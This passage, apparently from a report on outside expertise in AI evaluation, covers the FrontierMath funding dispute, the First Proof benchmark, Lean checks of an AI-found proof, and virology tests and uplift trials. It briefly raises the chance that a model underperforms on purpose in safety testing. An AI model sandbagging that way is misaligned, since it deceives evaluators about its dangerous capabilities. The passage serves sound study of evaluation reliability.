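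The study's statistical model implies that, when sighted people pretended to be blind, an unbiased judge would be right about 68 per cent of the time if blind, 63 per cent if a specialist, and 59 per cent if another sighted person. The theory predicts this order, but the gaps are small, and the specialists did not clearly differ from the average judge. Blind people's imitations of sighted people were also imperfect, since by the same calculation sighted judges would be right about 63 per cent of the time.

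Length may have helped the judges too. Blind people's genuine descriptions averaged 338 words, and the sighted pretenders' averaged 184.

The researchers in this study asked everyone the same one question, which made the answers easier to compare. In the original game, judges write their own questions. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the nature of mixed methods*, value this because the players know the culture better than the researchers do and so act as "proxy researchers". A lab faces a similar choice between giving every specialist the same benchmark and letting each one probe the model as they see fit.

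Nobody has shown that success in the Imitation Game predicts how well a person designs or judges an AI evaluation, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. The Physics World reviewer argued that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the game, because the physicist has handled data and equipment. Likewise, a biologist with long experience of running experiments might spot a flaw in an AI lab's test without knowing the lab's jargon.

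### AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

AIDS research provides the best-known case of outsiders using a scientific language to change how scientists worked. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how American treatment activists, most of them without scientific training, taught themselves virology, immunology and statistics in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They studied trial protocols, went to conferences and questioned sympathetic researchers.

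Once the activists could argue in the researchers' terms, they attacked the design of the trials. Researchers wanted uniform groups of patients who took no other medicines, because this made a drug's effect easier to isolate. The activists replied that real patients took several medicines, and that forbidding drugs against deadly infections was cruel and encouraged participants to cheat. They won seats on committees of the federal AIDS trials network, and some leading researchers came to accept their arguments for broader entry rules.

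Collins and Evans count this as a success for interactional expertise. *Expertise revisited I* acknowledges that Epstein gives it less weight than they do, and there are other plausible causes. The activists organised protests, knew how patients behaved, and spoke for people whose cooperation the trials needed. Their fluency may have got them a hearing that they would not have kept without this leverage. A virologist on a lab's panel could learn to speak fluently about models and still have little influence if the lab could easily replace them.

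### Who decides which expertise counts

Collins and Evans introduced the concept of interactional expertise in 2002 as part of a wider argument about who should take part in technical decisions. Social scientists had shown that people without qualifications sometimes know things that officials need. Collins and Evans accepted this but worried that their colleagues had left no grounds for excluding anyone from those decisions.

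Collins and Evans took one of their examples from Brian Wynne, a British sociologist who had studied sheep farmers in Cumbria after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated their land. Government scientists ignored what the farmers knew about grazing and the local hills, and gave advice that proved wrong or unworkable. Collins and Evans classed the farmers as contributory experts in sheep farming. On this view, the scientists needed enough interactional expertise in sheep farming to understand what the farmers knew, and the farmers did not need to learn the language of radiation science.

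Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, both published objections in 2003. Jasanoff argued that institutions and political cultures help determine who counts as an expert, so an analyst can't sort people by expertise first and deal with the politics afterwards. Wynne objected that Collins and Evans took the question in dispute as given. Officials may treat a dispute as being about the size of a risk when the public is also asking who benefits and whether the institutions in charge deserve trust. In his foreword to *The Third Wave in Science and Technology Studies* (2019), edited by Caudill, Conley and colleagues, Collins recalls that critics accused him and Evans of bringing back technocracy.

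Collins and Evans answer by dividing a decision into a technical phase, which establishes the facts, and a political phase, which settles what to do about them. Public values belong in the political phase. They defend the division with the example of the British scare over the MMR vaccine, when many parents believed the vaccine had caused their children's autism. They hold that being a parent, however painful the experience, does not give anyone the expertise to establish the cause. Wynne thought the parents were right to demand more research. Collins and Evans replied that research money is scarce and that there was no more evidence against MMR than against anything else.

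On MMR, Collins and Evans have the stronger argument, because whether a vaccine causes autism doesn't depend on who is asking. But their division is harder to apply to AI labs. When Anthropic asked its biologists how much a model would help with a catastrophe, it had already decided to measure uplift and chosen what score would count as a warning. Those choices involve values as well as facts, and the company that made them also decides whether to release the model. A virologist with excellent interactional expertise could see that the question was badly framed but have no right to change it.

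Scholars also disagree about how much fluency a person needs. In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, Goddiksen finds the distinction useful but says that Collins and Evans draw it inconsistently and vaguely. CoLab's *Interactional Expertise*, from a research group at the University of Waterloo, values the concept because it could give recognition to people who are not usually regarded as experts. Collins and Evans fear that a looser definition would produce "interactional expertise lite", which anyone with strong opinions could claim.

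### What each side would have to learn

To keep the standard high, Collins and Evans suggest some checks for people who claim interactional expertise. One is whether they could pass an Imitation Game, even if only an imagined one, and whether the questions they would fail matter for the work at hand. Another is how long they have spent talking with the core specialists. A third is whether they know, without being told, which publications the specialists take seriously.

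Few outside specialists would meet this standard for AI models. The members of the GPT-4 red team worked 10 to 40 hours each, while Collins needed years. But a specialist may not need to pass as a machine-learning engineer to question a test. Collins's question about power recycling was whether the thing tested had the same configuration as the thing to be built. A virologist could learn a great deal by asking the equivalent question, whether the snapshot the panel used had the same tools, prompts and safeguards as the version the lab would release. The virologist could also ask about refusals and whether the model had trained on any of the test questions.

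Evidence from other laboratories suggests that modest fluency can be enough to ask such questions. *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) describes outsiders who joined scientific teams. Michael Gorman, a psychologist, spent parts of two years advising on a materials-science project. He couldn't do the experiments and was almost certainly far less fluent than Collins, but he learned enough to discuss which ones a student should run. In another laboratory, questions from Erik Fisher, a humanities scholar, prompted a researcher to try a different compound, which gave a better yield and fouled the instruments less. The participants chose to report these successes, so the cases don't show how often modest fluency is enough.

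A lab employee who commissions a virology test has to learn in the other direction, like the government scientists in Cumbria. They need to know which steps competent people often fail at, which protocol errors ruin the experiment and which are minor, and whose judgement other virologists trust, but they don't need to be able to grow a virus themselves. When specialists disagree as sharply as the chemists did over Mythos 5.1, an employee with this knowledge could ask the dissenter what the others had missed, rather than only being able to average the scores or pick one.

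Learning can also go both ways. Shannon Conley, a political scientist, spent three months in a genetics laboratory in Vancouver. Its members at first suspected her of looking for damaging information. She learned to copy DNA well enough to teach the technique to a student elsewhere, while a researcher in the laboratory learned some sociology from her and began to see how the work looked to outsiders.

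Conley could do this because she was in the room every day. AI labs can get similar contact with biology by hiring biologists, but outside specialists can't arrange such contact with a lab. They learn about its models mainly through conversations the lab chooses to have, often under a non-disclosure agreement that stops them from discussing what they learn with anyone else.

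## Mathematicians and the FrontierMath benchmark

In 2024, more than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI. Epoch, a research organisation that measures AI progress, is one of several intermediaries between specialists and labs. OpenAI was paying for the work, but many of the mathematicians learned this only after the company had used the benchmark to advertise a new model.

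### The commission and the announcement

Epoch AI wanted problems hard enough to challenge the best models, and it approached several funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025), published by Epoch, sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could therefore run the test in-house as often as it liked.

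Epoch's job advertisements offered mathematicians between $300 and $1,000 a problem, depending on quality, and another $2,000 a month for full-time contributors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Most of the GPT-4 red teamers interviewed had earned $100 an hour, a rate at which $300 would pay for three hours.

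The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the contributors signed non-disclosure agreements covering only the problems themselves. To prevent leaks, Epoch told them not to email about the problems or write them up in common online editors. Meanwhile, OpenAI's own contract entitled it to most of the problems and solutions.

Epoch published the FrontierMath paper on 7 November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. At the time, no model had solved more than 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2 per cent. The same day, Epoch added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not explain until January, after a contractor had complained on an online forum, that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

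### Why the mathematicians didn't know

The mathematicians had promised Epoch to keep the problems secret. Epoch had a separate contract with OpenAI about ownership, access and publicity, and a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. Contributors could not have learned about either agreement with OpenAI from their own agreements with Epoch.

*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. In its formal statement, Epoch said it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told only some of them, and the contract doesn't explain why many others didn't know that a lab was involved at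 all.

Even knowing only that an AI company was paying would have helped mathematicians. They could have asked whether the company would see the solutions, and then declined, asked for more money or insisted on a written ban on training. Some people will also accept a lower fee from a research non-profit than from a company, so the missing information may have affected their fees as well as their decision to take part.

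Like the chemist with the 20 problems, the mathematicians received the fees they had agreed to, and the complaint was about what they didn't know when they agreed.

### Admissions, allegations and the use of the data

Epoch admitted that many contributors had not known about the arrangement and that it should have communicated with them more systematically. Besiroglu added that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to be open with them.

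According to The Decoder, the contractor alleged that contributors had still heard nothing after o3's announcement, and that most had believed only Epoch would use their work. Some critics thought contributors had joined to warn the public early about rapid progress, and would have objected to helping a lab speed it up. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have surveyed the contributors, so it is unclear how many would have refused.

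There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide o3's development. Mathematicians seem to have begun writing the problems only around September 2024, which left little time for the problems to influence the model. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set, which was still unfinished. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3, but the company had not replied by the time the article appeared. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know what OpenAI had trained on, but he had no evidence that it had trained on FrontierMath.

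The verbal agreement, as Epoch described it, also covered only training. A lab can exclude a test from its training data but still run it on every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. Over time this fits the model to the test, so the score overstates the model's ability on new problems. One contributor doubted that even a written agreement would help, because outsiders couldn't check whether the lab had followed it and people often train on data without noticing.

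FrontierMath's format added to this concern. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that every answer is an integer or a symbolic expression, so a computer can mark it. This also makes the problems suitable for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers.

The holdout set was better protection than a promise, but OpenAI would still receive the statements of its 50 problems and could, in principle, pay other mathematicians to solve them.

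### Whether later problem sets kept Epoch's promises

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. The first test of this promise was Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that OpenAI also funded. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and the page that replaced it in June 2026 both disclose OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark, so Epoch kept its promise of public disclosure. It is harder to establish whether every Tier 4 author knew this before starting, because the evidence would be in private invitations and contracts.

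Disclosure didn't change OpenAI's access, and secrecy also made errors harder to find. In its June 2026 revision, Epoch addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Mathematicians had vetted the problems, but only 12 of the 350 were public, so few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could have found the mistakes. Earlier scores on the benchmark were probably less exact than they looked.

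Epoch changed the terms for a later set, Open Problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns this set, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians proposed the problems and an editorial board reviewed them. Nobody had solved the problems when Epoch chose them, so there were no solutions for a lab to see in advance. A program called a verifier checks each proposed answer. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, though so far only OpenAI has. OpenAI still has an advantage because it can check as many attempts as it likes, but mathematicians can now find out about this before they contribute.

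Another set has no private answers or verifiers. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 unsolved problems from a public website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 candidates. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 a problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and four other models scored zero.

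### First Proof: mathematicians set the terms

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published their own test, First Proof. It had ten questions from their unpublished research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted the questions for anyone to try, with the answers encrypted until 13 February. They took no funding for the project, and none of them worked for or advised an AI company during it.

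This gave Abouzaid and colleagues much more control than FrontierMath's contributors had, but it took a lot of mathematicians' time. Once a question is published, nobody can use it again as a fresh test, and they estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few such questions a year. The group also couldn't avoid the labs completely, because they tried out questions on Google's and OpenAI's models before publishing them. Both companies kept the conversations for a time, even with the setting for sharing training data turned off.

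The second batch, in June, was a formal benchmark, and the mathematicians set the entry conditions. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026), a system had to use publicly available models, finish within 24 hours without human help, and let First Proof publish its output, logs and code. First Proof ran the tests itself. About 30 specialists then refereed 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. At least one solution passed for seven of the ten problems.

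The referees found faults that a program comparing final answers would have missed. The systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Several solutions to one problem copied phrasing from its author's earlier paper without citing it.

By then, First Proof was accepting unrestricted donations from labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It spent the money on creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for the referees, and did not use it to pay its editors or directors. The problem writers agreed not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September. A project that depends on donations from the companies it tests might still be tempted to go easy on them, but outsiders can read the referee reports and judge for themselves.

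First Proof has continued on similar terms. First Proof (2026) reported in October that the best system correctly answered nine of the ten questions in the third batch. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the solutions, the referees' reports and the logs. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls the project an independent assessment of the leading models.

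First Proof is independent partly because it tests only models that the public can already use. A panel like Anthropic's virologists needs access to a model before its release, which only the lab can grant. First Proof's conditions would therefore be hard to impose on the tests that matter most for a release decision.

### From writing problems to checking proofs

As models have solved harder problems, mathematicians have done more of the checking. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches the original problem,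 and no one had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's results.

Outsiders had more to work with the following month. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers:

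1. **Is the formal statement correct?** It came from Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all got the same exported proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched.
4. **Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?** Several separately written checkers accepted it.

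The communities certified the proof the next day. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check of all 175,187 files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to the scripts, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and to a later check of a version with only 76,000 lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof and instructions for checking it on a machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory.

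Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the same files through independently written checkers, without Anthropic's permission or a non-disclosure agreement. If everyone else had to trust Claude Code's reports, using it would be a serious conflict of interest.

The public files don't close every gap between what the lab knows and what outsiders know. They show that the proof is correct but not why it works, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument is still unfinished. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by Tao, list other details that labs often omit when announcing a proof, including failed attempts, costs and how much mathematicians guided the model. Alpöge also mentioned a constraint on the timing of the announcement, which had come up in discussions with Anthropic's leadership and which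 outsiders couldn't identify from the Lean code.

It is equally hard to tell from a finished proof who deserves credit. For its Open Problems, Epoch AI relies heavily on solvers' accounts to decide whether a person or a model supplied the main ideas. After one problem was solved, an author said it would probably be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the two. In September 2026, Epoch added a "human + AI" category for cases in which people actively directed a model that was instrumental in finding the solution.

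### Why most safety tests can't be checked this way

A Lean proof lets outsiders check a result without trusting the lab or having its private knowledge. Most safety evaluations have no equivalent, partly because there is no agreed formal statement to check. Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis, but no public library defines "meaningful uplift" precisely enough for a computer to decide whether a virology panel found it.

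Many safety claims are also about what a model cannot or will not do. One valid proof is enough to establish a theorem, but a model's failure to plan an attack doesn't show that it can't plan one. The tester may have used poor prompts, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. More testing can make the claim that the model lacks the ability more credible, but doesn't prove it.

The evidence is also often impossible to share. Publishing a detailed biological plan to show that a model can write one could help someone carry it out, and publishing the questions would spoil them as a test. Even if outsiders had every question and answer, they couldn't repeat the evaluation without the model snapshot the lab used, which may never be public.

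Labs could still borrow part of First Proof's method. First Proof posted encrypted answers before the public tried the questions, which made it hard to change the answers afterwards. A virology panel and a lab could post an encrypted copy of the scoring rules and the cut-off for concern before testing begins, then let an auditor check that neither had changed. This would stop the lab from quietly adjusting the standard after seeing the scores, though it wouldn't make the experts' judgements correct.

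FrontierMath is only one case, and mathematics is unusual in how much of its evidence can safely be public. The case shows that specialists can do skilled work for a lab without knowing it, even when an intermediary is free to tell them that a lab is involved, but it can't show how often this happens. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company wanted to advertise o3's score, and learned that the mathematicians hadn't known about that role because a contractor complained. If a lab commissions a test purely for internal use and everyone involved keeps quiet, outsiders may never learn of it.

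## Virologists, expert panels and uplift trials

Unlike the First Proof mathematicians, virologists who test AI models can't publish all their evidence for anyone to check. Much of what they know about laboratory work is also tacit. AI labs have drawn on this knowledge through test questions, expert panels and experiments on novices, and the results often conflict on how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

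### Turning laboratory experience into a test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and CAIS published in April 2025, covers experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention research organisation, wanted to measure the advice researchers usually get from colleagues in lab meetings and hallway conversations. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organisation recruited many of the question writers by talking to virologists at a conference, because the project was hard to explain in a cold email. Contributors needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had almost six years on average.

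Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The writers only had to pick a particular failure and write true and false statements about it. They didn't have to explain how they recognise a failing experiment in general, which few of them could have done.

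Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions, with neither side knowing who the other was. SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, less than two-thirds of those submitted, and 221 of them included an image. SecureBio also excluded a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

The test covers only some kinds of tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes judgement that experts could write down but usually haven't from "somatic" knowledge, such as muscle memory. Written questions can test the first kind, but not physical skills such as keeping one's hands steady.

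For the expert baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their stated specialties. They averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test. It outscored 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions matched to their specialties.

Those results are from 2025, and models have improved since. SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52 per cent in April 2026, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists a score of about 54 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Anthropic reported 57 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in its April system card, but labs and outside evaluators set up their tests differently, so a gap of a few points means little.

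Higher scores have made the test less useful for ruling out danger. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that companies used to cite scores below the experts' as evidence of low risk, but can no longer do so on most biology benchmarks. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that researchers no longer learn anything new from many benchmark tasks, although some hard ones still separate newer models from older ones.

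### What a score of 22 per cent means

The scoring rule accounts for much of the virologists' low baseline of 22.1 per cent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format used for the VCT and similar tests. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and a person or model must identify all the correct ones, with no credit if they make a single mistake.

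Suppose someone judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and that mistakes are independent. The chance of getting a question with *n* statements entirely right is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Working backwards from the published scores gives the accuracy on single statements that would produce them:

| Statements per question | Accuracy behind the experts' 22.1% | Accuracy behind o3's 43.8% |
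|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 81% |
| 7 | 81% | 89% |
| 10 | 86% | 92% |

With seven statements per question, a virologist who was right about 81 per cent of them would score 22 per cent on the test. If the test gave credit for each statement, the same answers would score 81 per cent for the experts and 89 per cent for o3, and the model would no longer appear to have doubled the experts' score. These figures are illustrative, and the true accuracies are probably somewhat lower, because someone who misunderstands an experiment is likely to get several statements wrong at once. The all-or-nothing rule is also defensible, since one undetected fault can ruin an experiment.

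Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account of the test remembers taking failed experiments to several colleagues in turn, so the ban on consulting colleagues removed a normal part of the job.

SecureBio's explanation of the low scores supports the same conclusion. Each answer records a consensus among a few virologists, and a model trained on the whole field's writing may predict that consensus better than any one specialist. It might be fairer to compare the model with a small group of virologists, who would probably do better together than they did alone.

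### What a panel can notice

An expert can respond to a model's answers, unlike a fixed question. OpenAI wanted the biologists on its panels for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to test whether the models could move a motivated novice materially closer to doing the work competently. The biologists used scenarios of their own to score how much the models helped novices and experts, and noted where a model gave real help with a step and where it only summarised. OpenAI included the results in its assessment of whether to deploy the models.

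SecureBio's own experts did similar work on GPT-5.5. Three people with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking to the model. They found that it sometimes refused a request and then partly answered it. When they gave it a research aim and a set of samples and asked for a plan, it proposed experiments that largely matched those of a study that was still unpublished. Only someone who knew about that study could have made the comparison, and the model could hardly have memorised the answer from a paper.

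Outsiders can't easily check judgements that depend on private knowledge. If two panellists choose different scenarios, the gap between a score of 3 from one and a 1 from the other may reflect the scenarios more than the model. There is usually no control group to show what the same person could have done with a search engine.

Even so, labs now rely heavily on these judgements. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons depended mostly on what experts and non-experts saw the model fail to do in red teaming. In June 2026, Anthropic called its conclusion about an earlier model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than before, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

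### Trials with novices

Uplift trials can test real novices, so experts don't have to imagine what a novice would do. The first trials were small or involved only written tasks. In a study published in 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 teams plan attacks and found no significant difference between teams with a model and teams with only the internet. In OpenAI's trial that year, which had 50 biology experts and 50 students, participants with GPT-4 gave slightly better answers, but the difference could have been due to chance.

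Laboratory trials were smaller still. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one that Anthropic reported in 2025, which had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. In another, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a standard procedure. The group with access to a model did somewhat better, but there were too few people to conclude much.

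Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus, using materials chosen to be safe. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no laboratory instruction. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

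The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models making success much rarer or more than twice as common. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and at the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

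Other measures favoured the group that had the models. It did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, it suggests that the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean the models were no help.

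The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large labs, funded the trial along with two philanthropies, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Labs would have welcomed a finding of little uplift, but the researchers had registered their main measure in advance and assessed the samples blind, which would have made it hard to steer the trial towards that result. They also report that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

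### How well experts predicted the result

The Active Site trial also provides a rare check on expert judgement. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) estimated that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks. Both estimates were too high, and the trial did not show the large benefit that the forecasters expected from the models.

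Most of the work was harder for novices than the researchers had expected from their expert advisers and pilot tests. But one core task, thought to depend on skills people learn from a mentor, was much easier than they had expected, and more than half of the internet group completed it without a mentor.

These forecasts differ from a panel's scores because the forecasters were predicting a whole trial and had not spent hours with one model. But a panellist who scores a model's help to a novice also has to guess what novices find difficult, and the trial shows that knowledgeable people can get this badly wrong. A lab could easily ask its panellists to predict the results of each trial before it starts, and over several trials it would learn whose judgement to trust.

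According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. This suggests that trials can narrow disagreements among specialists, though the estimates they agree on may still be wrong. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

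### Why tests and trials disagree

A computer-based trial had very different results from the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets, including the VCT. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog commentary, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, so even the novices with models were usually wrong.

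Part of the difference is in the tasks. A test question identifies a problem, describes it in the right technical terms and offers possible answers. In a laboratory, the novice must notice the problem and describe it before a model can help. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can do this and can also spot bad advice, while novices often can't. Participants in both of their groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it.

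Poor use of the models may also have held people back. In the computer trial, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a photograph to one. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed on the one task where the researchers could test for this, so more practice might not have been enough.

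A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that bad advice was another cause. It re-examined one task in the Active Site trial that required participants to choose the right materials before doing any practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. However, many had requested several materials, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method.

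This raises the success rate at the practical stage from 12 out of 56 (21 per cent) to 12 out of 29 (41 per cent). People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have matched them even with better advice. Still, the finding matters for today's models, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

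Trials therefore go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. In METR's post, one of the trial's authors proposes running a large trial about every six months and using it to check the benchmarks that labs run on each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and the VCT an estimated $400,000, but the author argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money.

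The biggest gap is in who takes part in the trials. Anthropic's more serious threshold concerns well-resourced teams making novel weapons, and a trial of beginners provides little evidence about them. In Anthropic's written trial with biologists, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, warns against comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study and recommends reporting them separately for each type of user.

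The choice of comparison also affects what a trial can show. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a small written trial in which novices used either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. Two outside specialists helped a testing firm write the 14-item weighted marking scheme. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Because it had no internet-only group, it couldn't show how much help either model gave. Even a much larger trial with the same design could only have shown whether Beam added to the risk from Kimi K3.

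### Secrecy and outside criticism

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. Reflection's marking scheme lists what a plan needs to succeed, so an attacker could use it as a checklist. An expert's list of the errors in a model's plan could likewise show an attacker what to correct. Nobody can recall such material once it is public. The danger is not purely hypothetical, as Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists from using Claude for biology research that the company found concerning. Secrecy also helps keep test questions out of training data.

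But secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. The VCT's answers are not public, although TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum. A lab can therefore examine questions that an independent virologist can't. SecureBio has noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagree with the experts' answers. Outside virologists could help decide whether the models or the answers are wrong, but only if they could see the questions. The errors that Epoch AI found in FrontierMath suggest that wrong answers are a concern even when a test is carefully reviewed.

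A lab can also cite safety to withhold something embarrassing, and a reader who sees only a blacked-out passage can't tell whether it did. Under its contracts with outside assessors, OpenAI also reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

Some secrecy is avoidable. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio replaced sensitive phrases with general descriptions but published the scores, the hours its experts spent and their main criticisms. Active Site used safe substitutes for dangerous materials, which let it publish its methods and analysis code. An advisory board, with one representative each from the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, still had to authorise publication. Nothing suggests that the board suppressed anything, but funders who help decide whether a study is published could in principle block an unwelcome result.

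When full publication would be dangerous, a second team can check the private records. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the impression given by the Active Site trial because they had the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. A critic with only the published paper would have seen 56 correct requests and had little reason to doubt them. But SecureBio and RAND, where the second team worked, had both helped with the original trial. Virologists without such connections may be freer to criticise a study, but they are less likely to see its records.

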